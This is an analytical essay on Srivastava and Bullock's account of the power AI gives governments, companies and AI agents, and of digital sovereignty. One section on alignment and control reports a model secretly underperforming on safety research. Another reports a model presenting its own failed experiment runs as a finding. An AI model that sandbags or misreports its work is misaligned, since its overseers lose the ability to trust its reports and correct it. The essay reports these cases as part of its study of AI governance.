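# Srivastava and Bullock on AI Companies, Global Governance and Digital Sovereignty

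## What is this essay, and what does it mean by power?

*AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (2024) is an essay by the political scientist Swati Srivastava and the governance scholar Justin Bullock about the power that artificial intelligence confers in world politics. It belongs to the study of global governance, the part of international relations that examines how rules and outcomes come about across borders without a world government. In this literature, a "global governor" is any actor that exercises power across borders, whether a state, a company or another body. Srivastava and Bullock ask what power AI gives governments, companies and AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue goals and act with little or no human direction. They also ask whether the companies that build AI are displacing states.

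Srivastava and Bullock argue that governments will claim more authority over AI companies and also govern through them, rather than be replaced by them. The two sides will therefore cooperate and fight at the same time. Four months before the essay appeared, Srivastava predicted in E-International Relations' *Interview* (2024) that states would "both assert control over AI and control through AI". "Digital sovereignty", in the essay's title, is a contested term for authority or control over digital technology, data and infrastructure.

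The essay is still a draft. Srivastava and Bullock posted it on arXiv, a public server for research papers, on 23 October 2024, and that first version, 21 pages long, is the only one there. Srivastava still listed it under works in progress in her curriculum vitae of August 2026. People sometimes describe it as a chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* (2025), by Bullock, Chen and colleagues, and it is easy to see why. Bullock is the Handbook's lead editor, and the essay's reference list includes four Handbook chapters, all from the section on international politics that he edited. But the essay is not among the forty-nine chapters in the table of contents. (The 2025 date is that of the Indian hardback; Srivastava and Bullock date the book to 2024.)

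### The authors and their earlier work

Srivastava, who moved from Purdue University to the University of Maryland in 2026, studies companies that do the work of governments. Her 2022 book, *Hybrid Sovereignty in World Politics*, develops the idea that sovereign power is claimed as purely public but exercised by public and private actors together. One of her cases is the English East India Company, a trading company that became a ruler. In the interview she recalled finishing the book and wondering who today's East India Company was. Facebook was then in the news because Cambridge Analytica, a voter-profiling firm, had obtained its users' data. She saw similarities between the East India Company and technology companies, including global reach and a lack of democratic accountability. One difference she saw was that technology companies present themselves to their users as defenders of human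 rights against governments, while their own moderation of posts can violate those rights.

Bullock's background is in public administration. According to a think-tank profile, *Justin Bullock*, he taught at Texas A&M University from 2014 to 2021 and has since worked at Convergence Analysis, a research organisation concerned with advanced AI. His articles from 2019 to 2022 examine discretion, an official's freedom to decide how a general rule applies to a particular case, and what happens to it when an agency adopts AI. This background shows most clearly in the essay's discussion of AI agents. Srivastava and Bullock point out that governments and corporations already pursue goals that do not fully match those of the people inside them. In their view, AI agents join the non-human actors, including bureaucracies, that scholars of global governance have studied for decades.

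The nearest forerunner of the essay is an article that Srivastava wrote alone, *Algorithmic Governance and the International Politics of Big Tech* (2023). It appeared in print in September 2023 but had been online since 23 November 2021, according to Cambridge University Press's *From the Editors*. That was a year before ChatGPT was released, and the article is about an older kind of AI, classification algorithms. These learn patterns from very large databases and then sort people, images or posts to predict something about them. Srivastava uses the term "algorithmic governance" for cases where people and institutions defer to such automated decisions.

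One claim is that algorithms create new private authorities, meaning non-state actors that make rules for others. States often delegate such authority, but Google, Amazon, Facebook and Apple largely took it up themselves. Facebook's rules on what users could post grew from a short document to more than 10,000 words, and software now enforces them alongside human moderators. Srivastava doubts that this authority is legitimate. A private body can earn deference through expertise, as scientists do, or because a state or the people it governs put it in charge. She thinks the large technology companies have neither basis, since Facebook is no expert on regulating speech and nobody asked it to govern. The company's Oversight Board, a panel of 40 outsiders that reviews its moderation, did little to make its authority more legitimate. When Srivastava wrote, the board had issued 18 decisions, while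 users could appeal about 200,000 posts a day.

She also claims that algorithms widen the dealings between states and companies, which run in several directions. States come to depend on companies, as when American police forces use footage from Amazon's Ring doorbell cameras. Companies also resist states, as Apple did when it refused to unlock the iPhone of the gunman in the San Bernardino attack. And states restrain companies, for instance through the European Union's data protection law, which allows fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's global revenue. A company can be in several of these positions at once. Amazon, for example, was a partner of American police while the US Department of Justice was investigating it over competition.

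That observation already contains much of the 2024 argument, but the article has no way to sort the kinds of power involved. It uses the power of "Big Tech" to cover Facebook's influence over a legislator, over a newspaper that needs its traffic, and over a user's idea of what is normal, though these work by different means. To distinguish them, Srivastava and Bullock went back to an old dispute in political science.

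### Three faces of power

The dispute began over who ran American cities. Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), held that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B "to do something that B would not otherwise do". He then looked for such power in New Haven, Connecticut. As Baldwin recounts in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, Dahl examined decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations, and judged the people whose proposals succeeded to be the most influential. These were different people in each area, and Dahl concluded that no single elite governed the city.

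Bachrach and Baratz (1962), in *Two Faces of Power*, replied that this method detects power only in open contests. A group that can keep a proposal off the agenda wins without a vote for researchers to count. Power therefore includes control over which questions come up for decision.

Steven Lukes went further in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). Both earlier accounts assume that the weaker party knows what it wants and fails to get it. Lukes argued that power can also shape what people want, so that they comply willingly and no grievance forms. One of his cases was Gary, Indiana, where steelworkers put up with polluted air. Baldwin's objection to that case shows how hard it is to prove that such power was used. Lukes assumed that the workers did not have to choose between clean air and their jobs. If they did, they may have understood their interests well and accepted the pollution to keep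 their jobs, without anyone shaping their wants.

Baldwin also rejects the usual account, in which each later author widened a concept of power that had been too narrow. Dahl's "get" leaves open how A influences B, so it can cover agenda control and the shaping of desires, as Lukes conceded in 2015. Dahl himself once calculated that one could distinguish some 14,000 types of influence. Baldwin thinks the dispute was much more about how to detect power than about what power is. Srivastava and Bullock do not discuss this dispute, and they present Dahl's idea as A *compelling* B, which is narrower than his own wording. This matters little for their purpose, because they need a checklist of the ways AI can give an actor influence, and the three faces provide one whether or not Dahl's definition already covered them all.

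Lukes's later change of mind matters more for reading the essay. In 1974 he held that power over someone always works against that person's interests. He gave this up in 2005, and Baldwin lists seat belts, teaching and parenting as the examples that persuaded him. So a company or government that leads people to accept AI in some part of their lives may well be exercising power, but deciding whether this harms them requires separate evidence.

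### Instrumental, structural and discursive power

Srivastava and Bullock take their terms from the political scientist Doris Fuchs, who adapted the three faces of power to the study of multinational companies. Fuchs and Lederer (2007) explain this adaptation step by step in *The Power of Business*. They objected to the common practice of comparing a company's size with that of a national economy, because such figures do not explain how money turns into political influence.

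Dahl's idea becomes **instrumental power**, which is direct, observable influence over what others decide or do. For companies this mostly means lobbying and campaign finance, while for states it includes force.

Fuchs and Lederer turn Bachrach and Baratz's agenda-setting into **structural power**, influence that comes from an actor's position. In an example they borrow from British politics, banks in the City of London could move billions of pounds abroad in seconds, and that ability might influence a Labour government more than anything the banks' lobbyists said. Fuchs and Lederer also go beyond Bachrach and Baratz by arguing that an actor that controls networks or resources others rely on can make rules itself and enforce them, as well as keep questions off the agenda. This addition matters a great deal for AI, since a company that controls scarce computing resources can set terms for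 everyone who needs them.

Lukes's shaping of wants becomes **discursive power**, influence over what people want, believe or regard as normal. It depends on an audience willing to listen to the speaker and trust them at least a little. Fuchs and Lederer therefore tie it closely to legitimacy and call the discursive power of business potentially fragile, because the public can withdraw its trust.

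An actor can combine the three kinds of power or use one to make up for another. A company that cannot credibly threaten to leave a country can lobby harder, and one that has persuaded the public may hardly need to lobby. Srivastava and Bullock illustrate the combination with Apple's Vision Pro, a headset that lays digital images over the wearer's view of the room. Apple uses all three kinds of power through this product, so a regulator who looked only at its lobbying would miss the other two. Apple would use instrumental power if it lobbied a regulator over what the headset's cameras may record. Its structural power would lie in its control of the operating system and the app store, since developers who want to reach the wearers have to accept Apple's terms. Discursive power would be at work if people came to find it ordinary to wear a computer on the face, with cameras running, around others.

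Srivastava and Bullock hold that structural and discursive power are harder to see than instrumental power, and that discursive power is the hardest to oversee. Fuchs and Lederer already give the reasoning. Lobbying, a form of instrumental power, involves meetings and payments, which investigators can look for even if the records are poor and the effect on a decision is uncertain. Structural power may leave no trace, because a government that knows a company could take its investment elsewhere will adjust its plans without being threatened. With discursive power, the people affected may not perceive a conflict of interest. Oversight usually starts from a complaint or from a decision that a court or regulator can review, and there may be neither when people's wants have shifted gradually.

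If structural and discursive power leave little evidence, claims about them are easy to make and hard to test, which is a problem for anyone who uses the framework. Fuchs and Lederer admit that the extent of corporate agenda-setting power has always been controversial, and they describe the evidence on discursive power as sketchy. An argument that AI gives a company discursive power needs some evidence that people would have wanted something else without the company's efforts, and Baldwin found no such evidence in the case of Gary.

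### Violence, markets and rights

Fuchs built her categories for business. Srivastava and Bullock extend them to governments and AI agents, and add a second dimension by dividing the areas where power applies into three domains. *Violence* covers the use of force and the decisions behind it. *Markets* covers production, trade and finance. *Rights* covers what individuals can claim against those who govern or employ them, such as privacy, due process and freedom from discrimination. Three kinds of power across three domains give nine combinations, and Srivastava and Bullock look for examples of each.

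The domains overlap. For instance, Srivastava and Bullock discuss automated hiring under rights because it can discriminate against applicants, but hiring is equally a matter of markets. The domains still suit their larger question. They write that people traditionally expect a sovereign to fight wars, collect taxes, write laws and defend rights, among other things. If companies or AI agents gain power in these domains, they gain it over work that states have long claimed as their own.

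## What power does AI give to governments, companies and AI agents?

Nine combinations of power and domain for each of three kinds of actor make twenty-seven cases. Srivastava and Bullock give at least one example of each, and the table below summarizes them. The column for companies includes other private actors, such as drug cartels and military contractors, because Srivastava and Bullock treat them all as private authorities.

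| Domain and kind of power | Governments | Companies and other private actors | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence, instrumental | Autonomous weapons; cyberattack and defence | Contractors' autonomous weapons; cartels' malware | Weapons that choose and attack targets |
| Violence, structural | Surveillance of the population | Predictive policing and spyware for profit | Machine planning in place of human judgement |
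| Violence, discursive | Personalised propaganda that justifies violence | Doorbell cameras and apps that heighten fear of crime | Weaker human sense of responsibility |
| Markets, instrumental | Tax enforcement; fraud detection | AI products and advice for profit | High-frequency trading |
| Markets, structural | Monitoring of export controls | Concentration of data, computing power and talent | More efficient use of scarce computing power |
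| Markets, discursive | Making automated welfare seem normal | Making AI seem a normal part of business | Speed and efficiency as market values |
| Rights, instrumental | AI in policing and courts | Surveillance of workers | Automated asylum rulings; mistaken identification |
| Rights, structural | AI that assigns cases and sets benchmarks for judges | Biased hiring tools; automation of jobs | Weaker bargaining power for workers; claims to legal personhood |
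| Rights, discursive | Persuading citizens to trade privacy for safety | Making data collection seem inevitable | Belief that machines judge without bias |

Some of these things have already happened. American officials use AI to look for fraud in claims to Medicare, the public health insurance for older people. US federal agencies reported about 1,200 uses or possible uses of AI in 2022. Other entries, such as an AI agent that rules on asylum claims, describe what might happen.

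### Surveillance, concentration and delegated violence

Government surveillance counts as structural power because it changes the state's position relative to the people it governs before any official gives an order. Srivastava and Bullock take this reasoning from the political scientist James Scott, who called a population "legible" when officials know enough about its members to govern them. A state cannot tax income it does not know about or arrest someone it cannot find. Scott wrote about older aids to legibility, such as fixed surnames and land registers. Cameras and phones now produce far more records than officials could read, but AI can sort through them, so a shortage of officials limits surveillance much less than it used to. People who know this may avoid a protest even if nobody has forbidden it. Srivastava and Bullock consider China's treatment of the Uyghurs the clearest case,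 and add that the same technologies are exported worldwide and common in democracies too.

The examples about rights involve a similar imbalance of knowledge. When a court uses AI to assign cases or to set a benchmark for judges' decisions, defendants may be unable to find out how the system affected them. American law forbids employers to discriminate by race or sex, but an applicant whom a biased hiring tool ranks low is also unlikely to find out.

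Companies' main structural advantage in markets comes from the large amounts of data, enormous computing power and scarce expert staff that the best AI models require. Few firms can pay for all of these, so everyone else has to rent access to the models. Srivastava and Bullock conclude that the large technology firms can charge monopoly rents, meaning prices above what competition would allow. These firms would not have to lobby or threaten anyone to do this, since their customers have few alternatives.

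It is easier to show that these inputs are scarce than that firms collect such rents. In November 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released an upgrade that was faster and cheaper than the previous version, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). A firm without serious rivals would have had less reason to cut its price. The cut does not rule out monopoly rents, though, because Anthropic's costs may have fallen faster than its price. Some of the rents may also go to chip suppliers. Srivastava and Bullock mention the soaring fortunes of Nvidia, which designs AI chips, and TSMC, which manufactures them.

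AI agents gain structural power over violence when people let them plan it. Governments have traditionally needed some human deliberation to justify using force, with someone considering whether an attack is necessary and answering for the decision. Officers deliberate less if they adopt a machine's plans, so Srivastava and Bullock expect human judgement to lose value and discretion to pass to the machine. They do not spell out the steps, but this could happen because staff who no longer draw up plans become worse at criticising them, and because officers have to explain rejecting the machine's plan but not accepting it. Officers might then keep the formal right to decide but hardly ever use it. Srivastava and Bullock add that people distanced from violence in this way may feel less responsible for it, and that leaders may find it easier to deny responsibility for acts they could not justify.

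It is less clear that the agent gains the power the officer loses. An autonomous weapon that does what its commander wants makes the commander more powerful, which is why such weapons also appear in the column for governments. The agent has power of its own only to the extent that it makes choices its commander would not have made.

### AI agents as governors

Srivastava and Bullock nevertheless count AI agents as possible global governors. They argue mainly by analogy with bureaucracies and corporations, which scholars treat as agents because they pursue goals, acquire resources and act in the world. Machine learning now produces systems that do the same. If these features are enough to make a bureaucracy an agent, they should be enough for an AI system.

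The argument does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious, a point *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) makes explicitly in a similar argument. People came to treat corporations and states as actors because it was practical, without having to believe that a corporation had a soul. On this view, an AI system is a "societal actor" once it makes organised decisions that others cannot ignore.

*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) takes the opposite position, that digital systems can never be legal or moral agents. It argues that responsibility requires someone whom others can persuade or deter, and that digital systems are too impermanent and too entangled with the corporations behind them to meet that requirement. It compares AI to the muscles, sinews and ligaments of a bureaucracy. AI amplifies what people in the organisation can do, but they keep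 all of the responsibility.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because one is mainly about power and the other about responsibility. An AI system can have large effects that nobody planned while the people who deployed it are still responsible for them. But the objection does show a weakness in the analogy. A court can influence a corporation through managers who fear prison and owners who can lose money, and an AI agent has no such people inside it.

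*How to Count AIs* (2026) treats this as a problem that law can solve. Agents can split and multiply, and the state cannot govern them because it does not know how to tell where one ends and another begins. The paper proposes the "A-corp", a corporate form that would link each AI agent to a human the state can already find and give the agents themselves something at stake. If this diagnosis is right, the surveillance example needs a qualification, because AI makes citizens more legible to the state but also fills the economy with actors that officials cannot tell apart.

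Srivastava and Bullock worry that legal personhood for AI could lead to imbalances like those in American campaign finance, where they argue corporate personhood has allowed money to count as speech. So the legal status that makes AI agents easier to govern might also give them claims against the people governing them.

How much power an agent has also depends on how much people leave to it. Srivastava and Bullock use a common scale with three levels:

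- **Humans in the loop:** people start the task and stay in control of it.
- **Humans on the loop:** people delegate most of the task but can stop it.
- **Humans out of the loop:** people take no active part.

Srivastava and Bullock mean their examples of AI agents to show systems with humans out of the loop, but several do not fit. Trading firms can halt their algorithms, and when a facial recognition program picks out the wrong suspect, a police officer still makes the arrest. The scale also describes formal arrangements, which can differ from what people do in practice. For example, a supervisor responsible for thousands of automated decisions an hour may be able to stop the system but not know when to do so.

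### Agents with goals that nobody chose

Delegation matters more because agents may not reliably do what their operators want. Srivastava and Bullock explain why using two problems from AI safety research. The *alignment problem* is that an agent's goals may differ from those of the people who design and deploy it. The *control problem* is that people may be unable to control agents that outperform them across a wide range of tasks.

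Misalignment and loss of control are each less serious without the other. People can correct or switch off a misaligned agent if they still control it, and an agent beyond their control is less dangerous if it shares their goals. If both problems remain unsolved, an agent could pursue goals that neither a state nor a company chose, and neither could stop it.

"Sovereign AI" usually refers to a state's aim of having AI built or run with its own infrastructure, data and workforce. An AI agent that nobody controls would be sovereign in a different sense. Achieving the first kind does not protect a state from the second, since a government could own the data centres, the data and the model, and the model could still pursue other goals. Srivastava and Bullock warn that such agents could make cooperation between states, companies and AI agents extremely difficult. This may be partly because a government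 cannot make credible promises about the behaviour of a system it does not control.

OpenAI has since described departures of this kind in its own models. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave limited internal access to a model trained for long-running tasks, then saw failures that its earlier tests had missed. The company paused access, added new tests and monitoring, and later restored limited access. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Both cases concern alignment much more than control. OpenAI could still withdraw the long-running model, but only after it noticed the problem.

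### What agents can do in 2026

The control problem becomes pressing when agents outperform people at general tasks. In 2024 Srivastava and Bullock thought this was still some time away. They wrote that agents could not effectively carry out all "or even most market-relevant tasks", a claim that now needs updating.

Some of the best evidence comes from the Remote Labor Index, a test built from paid freelance work. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, game development and video animation, which represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work. An agent has to complete each project from start to finish. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the score as the share of projects in which evaluators judge the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The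 Looming Labor Cliff*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 per cent in November 2026, while the best score about a year earlier was only a few per cent. GPT-6 Astra scored about 20.8 per cent.

However, a self-contained project is easier to hand over to AI than a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026) pointed out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in such tests are well defined, so even high scores would not mean that AI could take over whole professions. Their organisation, Epoch AI, which studies AI progress, then tested leading models on its own staff's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models met 65 per cent of the criteria that Epoch applies to human employees, but that Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

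One of the failures shows why a high score can be misleading. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their text limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. But Hong and colleagues had to drop basic chart-making from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six newer models tested met the standard for employees.

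In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judged Fable 5.2 *almost* as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He also noted that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs. So agents cannot yet take over most jobs, but they can do a large and fast-growing share of the computer work that a client can specify in advance.

Srivastava and Bullock argue that people cannot match the speed and scale of AI agents at any task the agents can do. Their main example in 2024 was high-frequency trading, where algorithms place the bids and offers. The argument now applies to a much wider range of work. But doing a job well does not by itself give an agent power over anyone. The firm that runs the agent decides what it works on and keeps the fee, so for now these new abilities probably add more to the power of companies than to that of agents.

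### Problems with the taxonomy

Srivastava and Bullock aim to map how *frontier* AI, meaning the most advanced general models, equips global governors, but much of their evidence is about older technology. They mention that Mexican drug cartels have used malware against journalists, but do not say that it involved AI. They also cite the Flash Crash of 2010, when the Dow Jones share index briefly fell by 1,000 points and high-frequency trading is thought to have played a prominent role. That was more than a decade before the models the essay is about. These cases show that software can shift power, but not what frontier models add. Personalised propaganda is a better example. Srivastava and Bullock compare it with the use of radio in the atrocities in Nazi Germany and Rwanda, but a language model can easily write a different message for each listener, which a radio broadcast cannot do.

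The cells also overlap. Autonomous weapons appear for all three actors, and Amazon's Ring doorbell cameras appear under both violence and markets. Predictive policing software is a company's product and a police force's tool, so it could go in either column. Comparing actors by counting their examples is therefore pointless. But the overlap illustrates Srivastava and Bullock's larger argument that public and private power are entangled, because the same product can empower a company and a police force at once.

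The table also does not show whom the power is over. Surveillance strengthens a government against its own citizens, while export controls strengthen the United States against China. Both count as structural power for governments, but a government could easily gain one and lose the other.

I find the discursive power of AI agents the least convincing part.

Srivastava and Bullock argue that the rise of global capital spread values such as profit and competition under the illusion of an "invisible hand", and that bureaucracy spread respect for roles and hierarchy under the illusion of "rational procedures". They expect automation likewise to spread values such as speed and efficiency under the illusion of "neutral AI". This may well happen, but no AI agent persuades anybody in this account. People's views change because companies and governments use agents, so the influence could just as well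 belong to them. A chatbot that talked its users into an opinion would have been a clearer example of an agent's own influence.

The most serious gap is that the taxonomy does not show which gains are largest. Catching more Medicare fraud and controlling the computing power that a whole industry needs each take up part of one cell, although the second surely matters more in world politics. Without some idea of size, readers cannot use the table to work out whether companies are gaining power faster than states, which they would need to know to judge whether companies are displacing states.

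Srivastava and Bullock would reply that they did not set out to measure AI's effects. They call the essay "agenda-setting" and its examples illustrative, and they present the taxonomy as a survey of the many ways governors use AI or might use it. They also wanted to include companies and AI agents, which overviews centred on states tend to leave out. Their reply is a reasonable answer to the complaint about measurement, since researchers need a list of possible effects before they can decide which to measure. It does not answer the complaint about older technology, because they chose frontier AI as their subject.

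## Do AI companies take sovereignty away from states?

Srivastava and Bullock wrote partly in reply to a well-known claim that technology companies are becoming powers comparable to states. Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Inflection AI, made this claim in *The AI power paradox* (2023). They describe an emerging "technopolar" order, in which technology companies have a kind of power within their own domains that used to belong only to states.

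### The technopolar order

Bremmer and Suleyman base the claim on who makes the important decisions. Outside China, a handful of companies determine what AI models can do, who may use them and for what. Governments cannot easily take over these decisions, because only the companies understand most of what they are building and because legislation is slow. The European Union needed a decade or more to regulate earlier digital technologies, and AI changes much faster. Restricting hardware has a limited effect, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, and others can copy or steal a trained model. Bremmer and Suleyman concede that small developers may eventually displace today's large companies, but AI would still develop outside government.

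*Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* (Bremmer, 2025) gives a more dramatic example from the war in Ukraine. Early in 2022 Elon Musk's company SpaceX supplied Ukraine with terminals for its Starlink satellite network, which kept the country online during the Russian invasion. Ukraine later asked Musk to extend the coverage to Crimea for a drone attack on Russian ships. He refused, and by Bremmer's account even the Pentagon could not change his mind. Musk, a businessman, had made a wartime decision that a president or defence minister would normally make.

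Similar claims still appear regularly. In *The table Carney wants a seat at?*, Newman (2026) argued that private firms are writing the rules of the AI era. Segal (2026) wrote in *The AI Balance of Power* that private laboratories increasingly rival states in power and reach.

Srivastava and Bullock reject a slightly different claim, that technology companies will *replace* states. They also misquote the sentence about technopolar power. In their version, companies hold power "in the domains once reserved by nation-states", but in the original, companies have state-like power in *their own* domains. Bremmer and Suleyman do expect AI to weaken Western states and extend corporate power far beyond the digital world. But they write that companies should not receive the rights of states, which act on behalf of citizens. They want companies to attend international summits and sign agreements on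 AI.

By 2025 Bremmer had moved closer to the essay's view. Governments had fought back with export bans and industrial subsidies, and technology companies had found that they could not scale up AI without state support. He now saw a "messy hybrid" in which a few companies and their leaders shape public policy in the United States, while companies in China serve the Communist Party's goals. Srivastava and Bullock also describe a mixture of public and private power, but they think states have long governed in this way, whereas Bremmer considers it a frightening new development.

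### A club that admits only states

Srivastava and Bullock use two meanings of sovereignty, and companies threaten states much less under one than the other. *Sovereignty as an institution* is the shared claim that only states hold final political authority. This claim can survive even when states control little. They quote the political scientist Janice Thomson, who observed that state control has risen and fallen enormously while the claim to ultimate authority has lasted for more than three centuries.

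The political scientist Samuel Barkin describes the states that share this claim as a "sovereignty cartel", whose members protect a common privilege by keeping everyone else out, however powerful. The largest technology companies are richer than most states, as oil companies were before them. But Srivastava and Bullock point out that none of these companies can join the United Nations or sign a peace treaty.

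A powerful company can therefore prompt states to claim more authority. European policymakers presented American technology firms as a threat to the EU's digital sovereignty, and the EU passed what were then the world's strictest AI rules. Rival states have a similar effect. A French government commission warned in 2024 that France could lose control of its future if it fell behind in AI, and the United States has tried to keep advanced chips from China. Companies sometimes encourage such fears. Nvidia's chief executive told governments that they must invest in sovereign AI, and most of them would need to buy Nvidia's chips to do so.

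Srivastava and Bullock get one detail of the American case wrong. They write that the CHIPS Act of 2022 makes it difficult for Chinese firms to obtain powerful chips. The Act mainly subsidises chip manufacturing in the United States. The Biden administration restricted sales to China through separate export controls in October 2022, as Weymouth (2025) recounts in *Digital Disintegration*. Srivastava had named the two measures separately in her 2024 interview.

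The correction helps their argument. Export controls, which bar Nvidia from selling its best chips to certain customers, are a clear case of a state asserting control over a company. A subsidy pays companies to do what the government wants done but cannot do itself. The United States was therefore controlling chip companies and relying on them in the same year.

Bremmer and Suleyman could accept nearly all of this account of the institution, because they concede that companies may lack sovereignty "in the traditional sense". A seat at the United Nations has little effect on who decides how an AI model behaves. But the legal position of states matters in practice, because a state can fine a company or ban its product, and the company has no matching legal power over the state. The company can only withhold its services, as Musk did, or leave.

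### Governing through companies

*Sovereignty as a practice* is the actual work of governing. This work changes over time. Early modern rulers did not collect rubbish, for example, but people now expect the state to arrange this. States also share the work with others, such as contractors who fight in wars and charities that deliver welfare. If governing has always involved private help, a state does not automatically lose sovereignty when it relies on a company's AI. The AI may let it do things it could not have done alone.

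One example in the essay is contact tracing during the Covid pandemic, when health ministries relied on Apple's and Google's operating systems. *Digital sovereignty and artificial intelligence* (Roberts 2024) gives a fuller account, in which the partnership looks less equal. Apple and Google offered software that let tracing apps work on both kinds of phone, but they designed it so that health authorities could not build a central database of infections. The United Kingdom and Germany had struggled to make effective apps and accepted these terms. France found them too restrictive for its health policy and went ahead with a separate app.

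The British and German governments gained a useful tool, which fits the practice reading. But two companies had decided a question about privacy and public health that governments would usually decide themselves. Whether a partnership strengthens a state therefore depends a good deal on who sets the terms and whether the state could manage without it, and Srivastava and Bullock say little about either.

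Together, the two readings give the essay's prediction of control *over* AI and control *through* AI at once. Srivastava and Bullock also explain why one should lead to more of the other. Partnerships between states and companies can produce great power, but other states and the public are less willing to recognise them as a legitimate authority. When a government depends on private AI, its claim to have the final word therefore becomes harder to believe. Srivastava and Bullock expect such governments to claim supreme authority over AI more often, even as they use it to stay powerful.

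There is a simpler explanation for the predicted pattern. As AI becomes more important, governments will probably buy more of it and regulate it more, as they did with cars. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to check whether the governments that depend most on private AI also make the strongest claims to control it.

### Hybrid sovereignty and the East India Company

The argument rests on the theory of hybrid sovereignty from Srivastava's 2022 book. She calls the claim that authority is indivisible and purely public *idealized* sovereignty, and the shared exercise of power *lived* sovereignty. Srivastava thinks scholars are wrong to treat only one of these as real. To scholars who look only at idealized sovereignty, every powerful company seems to be eroding the state, while those who look only at lived sovereignty cannot explain why people still care so much about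 who is officially in charge.

In *Hybrid Sovereignty in World Politics*, Srivastava illustrates this with Blackwater, an American security company whose employees killed seventeen Iraqi civilians in Baghdad's Nisour Square in 2007. By that year the United States had about 190,000 contractors and 160,000 soldiers in Iraq. An Iraqi witness later said that Blackwater had power like Saddam Hussein's and that it came from the United States. She adds that America's power in Iraq also came partly from companies like Blackwater.

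The arrangement made it hard to hold anyone responsible. When a drunken Blackwater contractor shot dead a guard of the Iraqi vice-president in 2006, he lost his job, was fined $2,000 and went home without facing charges. An American legislator said that a soldier would have faced a court martial, and that a civilian who did the same in the United States would have been arrested.

Srivastava distinguishes three forms of public-private relations by how formal and visible they are: contracts, institutional links and shadow relations. Contracts are comparatively formal and visible, as when a government pays a company to run a prison. The essay's example of shadow relations is PRISM, a secret programme through which American intelligence agencies obtained data from technology companies.

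The English East India Company went through all three forms. It began with powers that the English state had granted it, and Srivastava describes how it came to regard its sovereignty as a right instead of a privilege. She said in the interview with E-International Relations that people tolerated this hybrid arrangement for over 125 years. It became unacceptable only when public debate turned against the Company's "sovereign awakening", its claim to be sovereign in its own right.

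A company can do a state's work for a very long time without causing a crisis, provided it does not claim the state's authority. Today's AI companies fit this pattern, since they rarely claim to be sovereign and often describe themselves as partners of governments.

But the history also partly supports Bremmer's worries. London had final authority in theory, but this did nothing for the Company's subjects in India. If states take a century to reassert themselves, a company can do enormous harm in the meantime. Srivastava gives two reasons to expect a quicker reaction now: people are less willing to accept overlapping authorities than they were in early modern Europe, and better communications make private involvement in government easier to see. The second reason applies much better to contracts than to shadow relations, since few people knew about PRISM until a leak exposed it.

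### Europe's cloud and India's two options

Europe is the essay's best example of combining control over companies with control through them. The EU regulates American technology firms, and European policymakers also want a "sovereign cloud", meaning data storage and computing that Europe can keep under its own authority. But as Srivastava told E-International Relations, Europe can only build this cloud with the help of American companies, so the same policy goal leads it to both regulate and hire these firms.

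Germany has since gone further in this direction. Weymouth reports that it is working with OpenAI to develop a "sovereign" AI system for public services, and that the system will run in the cloud of the German software company SAP. The arrangement is meant to satisfy German data security rules, but it leaves Germany dependent on the United States, since OpenAI could withdraw its models or the American government could order it to. This risk became more concrete in June 2026, when, according to Fried of the Hudson Institute, the American government shocked Europe by temporarily placing export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models.

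Both Europe and the United States can therefore govern through American companies, and the United States can do so even in Europe. The French commission that Srivastava and Bullock quote made much the same point when it warned of "one-way dependence on other countries". European states may well lose more sovereignty to the United States, which has jurisdiction over the companies, than to the companies themselves.

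The essay's Indian example is weaker. Srivastava and Bullock quote an official who told the *Indian Express* in 2023 that India had two options. It could settle for having any AI ecosystem in the country, whether Google, Meta or Indian firms drove it, which the official did not think was enough. Or it could build sovereign AI, with a national computing infrastructure, and use it in areas such as healthcare, agriculture and translation.

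Srivastava and Bullock read the first option as treating sovereignty as an institution, where the goal is a self-sufficient ecosystem or at least one that the state controls. This does not fit what the official said, because an ecosystem that Google or Meta runs is not self-sufficient, and the official mentioned no state control over it. Google would be subject to Indian law in India under both options, so that form of control does not distinguish them.

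They read the second option as sovereignty as a practice, because AI would change how India governs. This fits the uses in healthcare and agriculture, but a government that insists on its own computing infrastructure is also asserting control over AI, which is sovereignty in the institutional sense. The second option therefore contains both kinds of sovereignty, and the first contains very little of either.

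This misreading does not damage the wider argument, because India wanted both to own more of its AI and to govern with it, the combination Srivastava and Bullock predict. But the misreading suggests that their two categories are hard even for them to apply to a real policy.

### Power without legitimacy

Roberts agrees that states and companies both cooperate and compete for control of digital technology, but he objects to calling this control "sovereignty" without asking whether it is legitimate. He says a sovereign needs authority, which he defines as legitimate control. For control to be legitimate, the people a technology affects have to consent to how others control it.

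Roberts considers two possible sources of this consent. *Input legitimacy* comes from people having a say in decisions, or at least from transparency and ways of holding the decision-makers to account. *Output legitimacy* comes from results that meet public needs. He finds that large technology companies have little input legitimacy. They have consulted the public about AI only in small and usually unrepresentative exercises, which avoided the companies' core business practices. He also rejects the idea that users consent by agreeing to the terms of service, because they may have no real alternative. Some of the people affected aren't customers and never agreed to any terms, such as those flagged as likely offenders by crime-prediction software that a police force has bought.

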